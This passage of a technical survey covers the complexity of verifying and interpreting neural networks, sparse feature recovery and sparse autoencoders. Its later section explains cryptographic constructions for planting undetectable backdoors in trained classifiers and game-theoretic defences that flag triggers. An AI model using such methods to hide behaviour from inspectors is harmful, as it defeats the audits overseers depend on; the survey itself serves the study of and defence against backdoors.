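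The proof encodes a clique problem in a network with very few inputs. Each point of the graph has one of k colours, and the clique must contain one point of each colour. The network has one input per colour. Each point gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of points have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. In outline, the network adds 1 to its output for each input that equals the number of a point of the right colour, and another 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum equals that of two points joined by a line. Because the sums are all different, one hidden unit's weighted sum is enough to identify a line. The output can reach k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists, and otherwise stays at least 1 lower.

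The same theorem settles a question in geometry. If the units of a one-layer network have no added constants, we can write its output as

f(x) = (sum of max(0, aᵢ·x)) − (sum of max(0, bⱼ·x))

where aᵢ·x is a weighted sum of the inputs. Think of each list of weights aᵢ as a line segment starting at the origin. Adding one point from each segment, in every possible way, produces a shape called a zonotope. Two segments in the plane give a parallelogram, and three give a hexagon. The first sum in the formula measures how far the zonotope A, built from the aᵢ, extends in the direction x, and the second measures the same for B. So f is positive for some x exactly when A sticks out of B. Deciding whether one zonotope contains another, a problem that also arises in robotics and control, is therefore hard in the same way.

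Froese and colleagues get a sharper result from a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve satisfiability with three literals per clause grows exponentially with the number of variables. It follows that the exponent of n has to grow in proportion to d, so going through all the regions is essentially the best possible method.

Researchers often suppose that real data lie near a surface with few dimensions. The theorem shows that checking would still be hard in general, even if that surface were perfectly flat and we had coordinates for it. With two or three inputs, though, the region method may be practical. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs is, however, fixed-parameter tractable in d. Froese and colleagues show that this advantage disappears with two or more hidden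 layers.

### Approximate answers

Someone who wants a small circuit may not need the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues consider five weaker demands:

- The circuit has at most c units more than the smallest, with the same c for all networks.
- The user picks any tolerance, such as 10% or 1%, and gets a circuit within that percentage of the smallest. Tighter tolerances may take longer.
- The algorithm is always fast and gives a wrong answer for only a small number of networks.
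- The algorithm flips coins, is always fast and has a high probability of being right on each network.
- The algorithm flips coins, is always right and has a high probability of being fast.

Under standard assumptions, they rule out all five for the optimisation versions of sufficient circuits, necessary circuits, ablation, clamping and patching.

These results rule out less than the list suggests. The second rules out a program that can meet every tolerance, but not one that meets a fixed tolerance, such as always finding a circuit at most twice the smallest size. In theorems like the third, a "small number" of failures usually means a number bounded by a fixed power of the problem size, out of exponentially many problems. A program that failed on 1% of networks would exceed that bound by far, so the theorem does not rule it out. In the last two results, the "high probability" is over the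 algorithm's own random choices, on a network that an adversary may have chosen, so neither result concerns typical networks.

None of the five demands allows an error in the network's output. If we accepted a circuit for the clique network whose output fell up to 10% short of the threshold, we would be looking for k points with at least nine tenths of the possible lines between them. That is a different problem, and the clique reduction does not show how hard it is. This is probably the most important gap in the circuit theorems, given how researchers judge circuits in language models.

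Theorists have largely closed the corresponding gap for checking. Soltanalian turns a logical formula into a network with one hidden layer, whose largest output is one third of the greatest number of clauses that can be true together. He combines this with a 2001 theorem of Håstad, which implies that no efficient program can distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which at most 90% of the clauses can be true together, unless P equals NP. For m clauses, the largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. An efficient program that estimated the largest output to within 5% could tell these cases apart, so no such program exists unless P equals NP.

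Froese and colleagues prove that approximating a network's largest output within any factor is NP-hard, because even an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of a million has to distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one. Checking is therefore hard even when the network is far from the borderline between safe and unsafe.

### Noise in the weights

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, takes exponentially many steps on some contrived problems but is fast in practice. Spielman and Teng explained this in 2004 using smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses a problem, small random noise shifts every number in it, and the analyst averages the running time over the noise. The simplex method is efficient on every problem by this measure, so its bad cases must depend on exact coincidences that a little noise destroys. If hard networks were equally fragile, training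 would be unlikely to produce them, because it starts from random weights and uses noisy data.

Soltanalian shows that networks can remain hard to verify under small random changes to their parameters. His starting networks have one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, and weights between −1 and 1. He adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and constant, then rounds the result to a fine grid and clips it to the range from −2 to 2. If a verifier that is always right had polynomial average running time over this noise for every starting network, NP would be contained in BPP, meaning that efficient randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP.

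Noise would break most of the simpler reductions. In the clause-counting network, the largest output is m for a satisfiable formula and at most m − 1 otherwise. This gap of 1 does not grow with the number of clauses, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian avoids this problem by using formulas that are either satisfiable or far from it. He sets the threshold halfway between 0.3m and m/3, which leaves a margin of about 0.017m on each side. He then bounds how far an error in each weight can move the output. Even if all the errors moved it in the same direction, their total effect would average only about 0.009m.

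The margin and the noise both grow in proportion to m, so the margin stays larger than the noise. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for the 64 or more clauses that the proof uses. Anyone with a fast verifier could therefore encode a formula as a network, add the noise, run the verifier and find out whether the formula is satisfiable.

It is unclear how much noise is too much, and Soltanalian calls his constant conservative. In his simulations, networks assembled from 128 small blocks gave the right answer about 99% of the time when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.042. At 0.063, the noise shifted the outputs systematically, and adding more blocks no longer made the answer reliable. Soltanalian built these networks to illustrate the mechanism and doesn't offer the simulations as evidence about trained networks.

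The theorem undermines the argument that hard networks are always rare coincidences. It is less informative about training, because noise of 0.0005 leaves a network very close to the one the adversary chose. The work is a technical report by a single author, who discloses relying substantially on language models to explore the proof and draft the text. Random shifts do not make checking easy, and Wurm contrasts this result with his own theorem on uncertain weights, which shows that the problem becomes ∃ℝ-complete when an adversary chooses the shifts.

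### Rounded arithmetic

The standard theorems treat weights and activations as exact numbers, but computers round them. Many deployed networks are also quantised, meaning they store each number in only a few bits. A proof about exact arithmetic can therefore fail for the rounded program that runs. Rounding might also make the computational problems easier or harder.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) notes that verifiers for quantised networks could handle only much smaller networks than verifiers for exact ones. As a theoretical explanation, it offers a proof that checking quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and the whole polynomial hierarchy, so rounding seemed to make checking harder.

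*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that checking whether some allowed input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete for quantised networks, just as it is with exact numbers, if linear inequalities define the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs. The hardness carries over because the networks in the reduction only use simple values such as 0, ½ and 1, which any reasonable format can store exactly. For a formula with 1,000 clauses, about ten bits are enough for the whole-number part.

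The PSPACE result uses a richer language for properties, which can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to this language, but their own theorems show that it isn't sufficient. If the network's weights are already in the quantised format, checking bit-level properties is still NP-complete. The problem becomes PSPACE-complete only if the number of bits is also part of the question and can be enormous. It takes seven digits to write "1,000,000 bits", but a single input in that format fills a million bits, so the input no longer serves as a short certificate. (This completeness result covers fixed-point numbers, and floating-point numbers with an exponent of fixed length.)

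Networks in practice don't use million-bit numbers, so rounding leaves checking them about as hard as before. The older tools for quantised networks must therefore perform poorly for some other reason, and better engineering may well fix the problem.

### Inputs that occur in practice

A sufficient reason for an image classifier's decision is a set of pixels that guarantees the decision whatever the remaining pixels are, even if they are random static. A candidate set can therefore fail solely because of images that no camera would produce. Restricting the guarantee to realistic inputs would make many explanations shorter and more useful, and one might hope it would also make them easier to find.

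*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies what happens if a second model, the detector, decides which inputs count as realistic. Its running example is a decision tree that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. The tree is simple, but recognising whether an image shows a digit at all may take a neural network. In that case, the detector determines how hard the explanation is to find.

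| Question about one input | Decision diagram alone | Diagram with neural detector | Perceptron alone | Perceptron with neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes reverse the output? | in P | NP-complete | in P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | Sigma-2-P-complete | in P | Sigma-2-P-complete |
| How many completions reverse the output? | in P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

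For example, suppose a trivial classifier accepts one particular input and rejects all others, so any change to that input reverses its decision. Finding the smallest change that also gives a realistic input then means finding the nearest other input that the detector accepts. This problem depends only on the detector, and it is hard if the detector is a neural network that encodes a formula.

Adding even a very simple detector can make decisions hard to explain. Suppose one perceptron approves applicants with at least 11 points, and a second classifies only totals of at most 11 as realistic. Turning a rejection into a realistic approval then requires changes that bring the total to exactly 11. This is the subset-sum problem again, and Amir and colleagues prove that deciding whether such changes exist is NP-complete, although each perceptron is easy to explain on its own.

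Two decision trees cause no such jump, because attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first gives a single tree of moderate size. Amir and colleagues claim the same for free decision diagrams, but this is doubtful, because deciding whether two diagrams both accept some input is already NP-complete when they test variables in different orders.

If the classifier is a neural network, adding a neural detector leaves the complexity class unchanged, since a slightly larger network can compute both. So considering only realistic inputs doesn't make networks easier to explain in the worst case, and it can make simple models much harder to explain. The results apply to a detector that gives a yes or no for every possible input, and do not cover explanations that only have to hold with high probability for inputs drawn from the data distribution.

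### Networks that training produces

None of these theorems specifically addresses the networks that gradient descent produces from real data. The noise theorem comes closest in form because it involves a probability distribution, but an adversary chooses the centre of that distribution. The small-parameter results cover depth, weight size and circuit size, which are easy to define, but training may limit some other quantity that matters more.

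One candidate for a small parameter is the number of unstable units, which are on for some allowed inputs and off for others. Soltanalian lists a bound on this number among the conditions under which checking might still be efficient. If the allowed inputs are slight variations of one image, many units may never switch. With 20 unstable units, a program has only about a million on/off patterns to try, however large the network is. Simple range estimates for each unit's incoming sum can identify many of the stable units with little computation. However, the number of unstable units depends on the set of allowed inputs as well as the network, and it tends to rise as that set grows, so this approach helps much less with guarantees about all inputs.

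Redundancy may make circuits easier to find, because a search is more likely to succeed if many circuits produce the same behaviour. But Adolfi and colleagues point out that these circuits are then competing explanations of that behaviour, and finding one gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

Sparsity may make features easier to read. If each input activates only a few of a network's many features, efficient algorithms can recover the features from the activations under certain mathematical conditions, which a trained network may not meet.

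## When sparse features can be recovered

Reading features from activations is the clearest example of a task that is NP-hard in general but efficient under conditions we can state. It starts from the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network gives each feature a direction in activation space, rather than its own unit, and has more features than dimensions. A layer with 768 units could reserve units for only 768 features, and a language model presumably needs many more. Only 768 directions can all be perpendicular to one another in 768 dimensions, but *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) explains that exponentially more fit if they may overlap slightly. The features then interfere with each other, which does little harm while few of them are active at once.

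If the hypothesis is right, an activation x is a weighted sum of the directions of its active features:

x = Dz

The dictionary D lists the directions, each scaled to length 1. The code z gives each feature's strength, which is zero for most features. Sparse coding is the problem of finding the code with the fewest nonzero entries, given x and D. Dictionary learning means finding D as well, from a collection of activations.

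### Three features in two dimensions

Take the features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) could come from C alone or from 0.6A + 0.8B, and sparse coding chooses C because it needs only one feature. The activation (1, 1) is more awkward. No single feature produces it, and three different pairs do:

| Code for (1, 1) | Active features | Total of the absolute strengths |
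|---|---|---|
| A + B | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25A + 1.25C | 2 | 1.5 |
| −⅓B + 1⅔C | 2 | 2 |

If the network activated A and B, no amount of computing time is enough to determine this from the activation and the dictionary. Any two of these directions can produce every point in the plane, so only codes with a single active feature are certain to be the sparsest.

### Why the general problem is hard

Once we know which features are active, finding their strengths only requires solving linear equations. The difficulty is choosing the set. If 40 of 4,096 features are active, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible sets. Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, proved that finding the sparsest code is NP-hard when a small error is allowed, and the exact version is also NP-hard.

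To see why, suppose there are six people and a list of possible teams of three, and we want two teams that together include everybody. Each person corresponds to a coordinate, and each team to a feature with a 1 for every member and a 0 for everyone else (the scaling makes no difference). The activation is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Two teams with no member in common add up to it exactly. Conversely, any two features that combine to produce it must cover all six coordinates, which two teams of three can do only if they have no member in common. For n people, deciding whether some n/3 of the listed teams include everybody is NP-complete.

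*On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) gives a reduction of this kind for sets of any size. The codes in the puzzle need no negative strengths, and *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* (Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, 2019) extends Natarajan's result to non-negative codes, the kind that ReLU units produce.

Tillmann's main theorem is about an unknown dictionary. Given a set of activations and a fixed number of features, it is NP-hard to find the dictionary that makes the codes sparsest overall. This holds even with only as many features as dimensions, so superposition is not the cause. Under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can even get within a constant factor of the smallest possible number of nonzero entries. (The number of features has to be smaller than the number of activations, or the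 dictionary could simply store each activation as a feature of its own.)

### A condition that makes sparse coding easy

Let m be the largest overlap between two different features, meaning the largest absolute value of their inner product. It is 0 if all the directions are perpendicular and 1 if two of them coincide. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, proved that if x has a code with k active features and

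k < (1 + 1/m)/2

then this is the unique sparsest code, and two efficient algorithms find it. Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy algorithm. It picks the feature with the largest inner product with x, fits the strengths of the features picked so far, subtracts the result from x and repeats the procedure on the remainder. Basis pursuit uses a linear program to minimise the total of the absolute strengths instead of the number of active features.

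The limit for the greedy algorithm comes from comparing the inner products of active and inactive features with x. Suppose the strongest active feature has strength s. Its inner product with x is at least s − (k − 1)ms, since each of the other active features can lower it by at most ms. The inner product of an inactive feature with x is at most kms. The algorithm therefore picks an active feature whenever 1 − (k − 1)m is greater than km, which rearranges to the condition above. The remainder after the subtraction is again a combination of the same k features, so the argument applies at every step.

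For m = 0.1 the limit is 5.5, so the theorem covers up to five active features. For m = 0.5 the limit is 1.5, so it covers only one. In the two-dimensional example, m is 0.8 and the limit is 1.125, and both algorithms fail to recover A + B. C has an inner product of 1.4 with (1, 1), against 1 for A and for B, so the greedy algorithm picks C first and ends with 0.25A + 1.25C. Basis pursuit returns the same code because its coefficients have the smallest total.

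Packing more features into a space forces them to overlap more. For N features in n dimensions, Tropp gives the bound

m ≥ √((N − n) / (n(N − 1)))

With 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, m is at least 0.0325 however the directions are arranged, so this condition can cover at most 15 active features.

Recovery may still work beyond the limit, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For random directions, a result from compressed sensing requires only that the number of dimensions exceed a constant times k log(N/k). With k = 40 active features out of N = 4,096, k log(N/k) is about 185. The result relies on the restricted isometry property, which roughly means that every small set of features is close to perpendicular. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that checking this property means checking a combinatorial number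 of sets. That makes it impractical to check, whereas computing m for the same dictionary takes only about 8 million inner products. But the condition based on m is too strict for a realistic case.

### Learning the dictionary

Random codes can also make dictionary learning easy. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gives an efficient algorithm for dictionaries with as many features as dimensions, the case that Tillmann's theorem shows is NP-hard. The algorithm works with high probability if the codes are random and each has at most on the order of √n active features.

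Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, allow more features than dimensions. Their algorithm finds the dictionary in polynomial time, up to the order and sign of the features, under these assumptions:

- Any two features overlap by at most μ/√n, where μ grows no faster than log n.
- The number of active features is at most a small constant times the smaller of N^(2/5) and √n/(μ log n).
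- The strength of an active feature averages zero, and its size stays between fixed bounds. Given which features are active, their strengths are independent.
- All features are active about equally often, and no three of them occur together much more often than they would by chance.

The algorithm compares pairs of activations. If two activations share no feature, their inner product is small because the many small overlaps between their features tend to cancel out. A large inner product therefore indicates a shared feature, and the algorithm uses these pairs to group the activations by feature. Within a group, the activations vary most along the direction of the shared feature, so the algorithm can recover that direction.

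The cancellation depends on feature strengths that average zero. That is doubtful for language models, where researchers usually think of a feature as either absent or present to some positive degree. A second theorem by Arora and colleagues needs neither the zero average nor the independence, but it allows only about as many active features as the fourth root of the number of dimensions. For 768 dimensions that root is about 5, though the theorem also involves an unspecified constant.

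### One pass instead of a search

Interpretability researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which avoid solving a separate problem for each activation. An SAE is a small network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder scores each candidate feature with a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. It then sets most of the scores to zero, for example all but the 40 largest. The decoder multiplies the resulting sparse vector of scores by a dictionary to rebuild the activation. Gradient descent trains both parts together so that the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Encoding a 768-dimensional activation with 4,096 features takes about 3 million multiplications.

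The encoder scores all the features at once, whereas matching pursuit subtracts the contribution of the features it has found before searching for the next one. O'Neill and colleagues prove that if there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together, no ReLU encoder that works in this single step returns the right code for every activation, even where another algorithm could.

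To see why, suppose some encoder did. When only A is active, A's score must equal A's strength. When only B is active, A's score must be zero or negative so that the ReLU removes it. Scores are weighted sums, so when both features are active, A's score is the sum of its scores in those two cases. It must still equal A's strength, so B must contribute exactly zero. This applies to every pair, so each feature's score cannot depend on any other feature. That would require as many independent directions as there are features, but the activation has fewer dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, a score for A that does not depend on B can only be the first coordinate, but that coordinate is 0.6 when C alone is active.

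This theorem holds even if a one-pass encoder gets only a single code wrong. O'Neill and colleagues explain that it is compatible with earlier proofs that one-pass encoders succeed on most random codes, and that it does not apply to encoders with several passes. The amount of accuracy lost by using only one pass therefore has to be measured.

On synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features, O'Neill and colleagues measured how well the recovered feature strengths, or codes, correlated with the true ones. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's encoder, and sparse coding, which solves for each code separately, scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the others by more than 10%. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also reports that solving for each code with the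 dictionary held fixed gives better codes on synthetic data.

O'Neill and colleagues had mixed results on GPT-2. They scored each feature by having one copy of GPT-4o describe it and another use the description to predict where it would be active. The median score was about 0.6 for the SAE and for sparse coding, and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. Sparse coding also reconstructed the activations less accurately than the SAE. They attribute this to poor tuning and may be right, but the advantage of solving for each code is well supported only on synthetic data.

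### Whether language models meet the conditions

Nobody knows a language model's true dictionary, so researchers can only test the conditions on learned ones. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that a learned dictionary satisfies k < c/m for a universal constant c. This is weak evidence, because the bound means little without a value for c.

Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time, on 768-dimensional activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. For each activation, they took the 80 features with the highest scores and measured how far these were from perpendicular. For a standard SAE, the typical overlap was equivalent to about 0.05, compared with 0.036 for random directions. Tropp's condition depends on the largest overlap, which is at least as large as the typical one, so it covers at most ten active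 features here, a quarter of the number in use. The SAE also left about 17% of the activations' squared length unexplained, while the recovery theorem assumes that x = Dz exactly.

They then trained the same SAE several times from different random starting weights. The dictionaries were fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between matched features, but on a given activation, two SAEs agreed on only about 23 of their 40 active features. Nelson and colleagues prove that the active features can differ even if training always finds the same dictionary. For some dictionaries, given any encoder, another encoder can reconstruct the activations just as accurately with different active features.

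They tried three changes to the SAE: allowing negative strengths, penalising overlap and giving the encoder five passes. They also tested the SAEs on synthetic activations of the same size, with 40 active features out of 4,096 in 768 dimensions. In the table, agreement between two SAEs is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in at least one.

| Data | SAE | Unexplained | Agreement |
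|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random directions | standard | 45% | 11% |
| Synthetic, random directions | all three changes | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| Synthetic, clustered directions | all three changes | 4% | 87% |
| Pythia-160M | standard | 17% | 40% |
| Pythia-160M | negative strengths only | 18% | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | all three changes | 15% | 38% |

Nelson and colleagues attribute the disagreement on Pythia to difficulties in training. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations have no unique sparse code, since their features may occur in correlated groups, whereas the synthetic features were independent. The number of possible sets cannot explain the disagreement, because it is the same for the synthetic data, where the improved SAE almost always found the same code. Overlap doesn't explain it either, because the features learned from clustered directions overlapped more than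 those learned from Pythia, and agreement was still 87%.

Disagreement between training runs is common in other models too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features recurred across runs for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when 64 were active at a time, 56% when 128 were, and almost none when 256 were. Stability fell as codes became less sparse, as the recovery theorems would suggest. How closely other features crowd around a feature also predicted well whether it would recur, which fits the theory too.

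The unstable features seem to matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns. In their synthetic model, several features share a small subspace, such as a plane. Different runs find the same plane but choose different directions within it, so an engineer could reasonably rely on the plane but not on any one direction.

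Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break up activations but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses. That seems right for the unstable features, though it may be too cautious for those that keep recurring.

### Linear probes

Someone who already has a concept in mind may not need a dictionary, because they can use a linear probe instead. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates and applies a threshold. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as activations from true and false sentences. The usual training losses are convex in the probe's weights, so every local minimum is global, and standard methods can get as close to the minimum as desired in polynomial time. Training a probe avoids the products of unknown weights that make training a whole network hard, because the activations are constants.

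A successful probe shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations, and the network may not use it. In the four-unit network from the section on circuits, the unit a equals the input x, so a probe can read x without error, but x has no effect on the output, which is always yes. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent. The units a and c in the same network determine both inputs exactly, but no linear probe on the four units can tell whether x and y differ, because no weighted sum separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1).

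## Cryptographic results on hidden behaviour

Wurm's theorem on triggers implies that, under standard assumptions, every efficient program for detecting them fails on some network. For certain kinds of network, cryptographers have proved the stronger result that a dishonest trainer can sample networks from a distribution on which every efficient inspector fails, while keeping a secret that makes the hidden behaviour easy to set off.

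### Two kinds of inspector

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The model does well on the bank's test applications, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by altering the application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The bank's tests do not reveal this because such alterations almost never occur by chance.

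To define "undetectable", Goldwasser and colleagues compare the backdoored network with one that an honest company would have produced using the same training procedure. A coin flip decides which of the two an inspector receives. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector can identify the network noticeably more than half the time. There are two versions of the definition:

- An inspector with query access can run the network on any input but cannot see the weights.
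- An inspector with full access sees the architecture, every weight and the training data.

Interpretability researchers usually have full access, so the second version matters more for their work.

### Why a detector would break the assumption

The theorem about query access applies to every training procedure. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under this assumption, a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient inspector with query access can detect. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find even one input on which the original and backdoored models disagree, an inspector would have to forge a signature.

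Seeing the weights does not make such an input any easier to find. However, an inspector who sees them may notice a signature check in the network, because the trainer does not try to hide it. The inspector would then know that something was wrong but would be unable to trigger the hidden behaviour.

The theorem about full access covers far fewer networks. It applies to random-feature models, which have one hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and keeps fixed while training the output weights. For a model with cosine units, the backdoor is undetectable if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. A similar result for ReLU units holds if it is hard to tell a random graph from one in which somebody has hidden a large clique, which is known as the planted clique problem.

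In the cosine case, the dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Suppose an efficient detector could distinguish the resulting networks from honestly trained ones with 60% accuracy. Someone with numbers of unknown origin could then train a network with them, run the detector on it, and learn with 60% accuracy whether the numbers had been tampered with. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient procedure can do noticeably better than 50%, so the detector cannot exist.

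The argument does not depend on how the detector works, so it covers every efficient interpretability method, including those not yet invented. It also limits checks for robustness. Suppose honest training always produced networks whose answers could not be reversed by slightly changing an input. In a backdoored network, every input can be changed slightly to reverse the answer, but no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored networks from the honest ones. An efficient verifier therefore could not certify the honest networks and reject the backdoored ones.

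Goldwasser and colleagues call the full-access result a proof of concept. People usually train all of a network's layers, and it is unclear whether the backdoor would survive training of the hidden layer. The full-access backdoor is also easier to misuse, because anyone who sees one altered input beside its original can alter other inputs the same way. It is an open question whether a trainer can avoid this weakness and still hide the backdoor from inspectors with full access.

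Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be made to survive further training. One can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. This would defeat only a careless owner, since anyone who checked the weights would notice that they weren't changing. Later work extends the research on planting backdoors, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a form of undetectability that holds even against inspectors with unlimited computing time.

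### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot tell whether a network has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when it arrives as an input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know the class of allowed functions, such as decision trees of a certain size, and every function in the class outputs yes or no.

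1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

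The defender sees the complete description of the function. Defence is possible only because the trigger is chosen at random after the original function is fixed. Suppose every function in the class accepts exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with the function that accepts it, then switch to one that accepts another random input. The defender would receive a function that accepts a random input, together with a different input that it rejects. Cases without a backdoor almost always look exactly like this, so the defender could only guess.

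The size of the class also matters, because the attacker's function must belong to it. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, each function outputs yes above some cut-off, and the original cut-off is 0.5. If the trigger is 0.7, the attacker can reverse its answer only by moving the cut-off above 0.7, which changes the answers for 20% of inputs. With ε = 1%, the attacker can do this only if the trigger falls within 0.01 of the original cut-off, which happens 2% of the time. A defender who always answers "original" therefore wins 99% of games.

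At the other extreme, suppose there are only ten possible inputs and the class contains all 1,024 patterns of answers. The attacker starts with a random pattern and reverses the answer on the trigger, which gives another random pattern. The defender cannot distinguish it from an unaltered one, and so wins only half the time.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this richness as the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. For the cut-offs it is 1, because no cut-off gives the answer yes for a smaller number and no for a larger one. For the ten inputs it is 10.

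### Learning the function again and voting

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the VC dimension almost completely determines who wins. The defender runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from those answers alone, and uses the new function to predict the answer on the input in question. If the prediction differs from the suspect function's answer, the input may be a trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

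The samples must be large enough to learn from but small enough that most miss the inputs the attacker changed. Christiano and colleagues use about 1/(5ε) inputs per sample. The chance that a sample contains a changed input is then at most 20%, and voting makes the resulting error negligible. The learning method's own error is at most d/m for a class of VC dimension d and a sample of m − 1 inputs. The defender therefore loses with probability at most about 3d/m, or 15dε.

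| VC dimension | Share of inputs changed | Inputs per sample | Defender wins at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 99.85% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 50%, by guessing |

No defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the probability of losing. The defender's chance of winning therefore approaches 1 only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

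The VC dimension of a class of neural networks grows with the number of weights, but this defence still works when triggers are rare enough. With a VC dimension of a billion, the defender wins 99% of games if the backdoor changes the answer on fewer than about one input in 1.5 trillion. If the inputs are random strings of 16 letters, a backdoor that changes the answer to a single string is far below that limit, because there are about 4 × 10²² strings. However, the learning method in this proof takes exponential time.

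### Defence with limited computing time

The defender can use the same voting method with any efficient learning algorithm. A class is efficiently learnable if some efficient algorithm, given random inputs with their correct answers, almost always finds a rule with a low error rate, whatever the distribution of inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class is also efficiently defendable, as long as ε is below a bound that shrinks polynomially with the size of the problem. Below that bound, a sample can be large enough for the learner and still be likely to miss the changed inputs. Single threshold units are efficiently learnable, for example, because a linear program can find weights that fit the sampled answers.

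Defence can also be much faster than learning, for example with decision trees. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random strings of yes/no values, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, no path repeats a question, and ε is one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). The defender counts the questions on the input's path through the tree and flags the input if there are at least 20.

To see why this works, suppose the trigger's path has k questions in the original tree and k\* in the backdoored one. Every input that gives the same answers as the trigger to all of these questions reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it. Such inputs make up at least 2^(−k−k\*) of the total. The trees can disagree on at most 10⁻¹² of inputs, so k + k\* must be at least 40. A random input reaches any given leaf after 20 or more questions with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, so with 1,000 leaves, the chance that its path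 is that long is below 0.1%. The trigger's path in the original tree is therefore almost certainly shorter than 20 questions, so its path in the backdoored tree must be longer than 20. The same bound keeps the false alarm rate below 0.1%.

This defence evaluates the tree once and needs no sample. Researchers do not know whether decision trees are efficiently learnable from uniformly random examples, so the result does not prove that defence can be efficient where learning is not. Christiano and colleagues prove this separation only for an artificial class of random functions, in a model where programs can consult a shared source of randomness. No efficient learner can predict these functions, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoor to choose. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a similar class exists in the ordinary model of computation.

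The defence for trees is especially relevant to interpretability because it examines how the function computes its answer. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic. A counterexample by Thomas Read shows that the obvious extension to Boolean circuits, looking for gates that receive unusual combinations of values, can fail. He found two formulas that disagree on a single input, although every gate in the backdoored one receives each combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. Monitoring the gates one by one would therefore reveal nothing unusual. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active on almost no inputs, so a defence may have to simplify a function before monitoring it.

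### Obfuscated circuits

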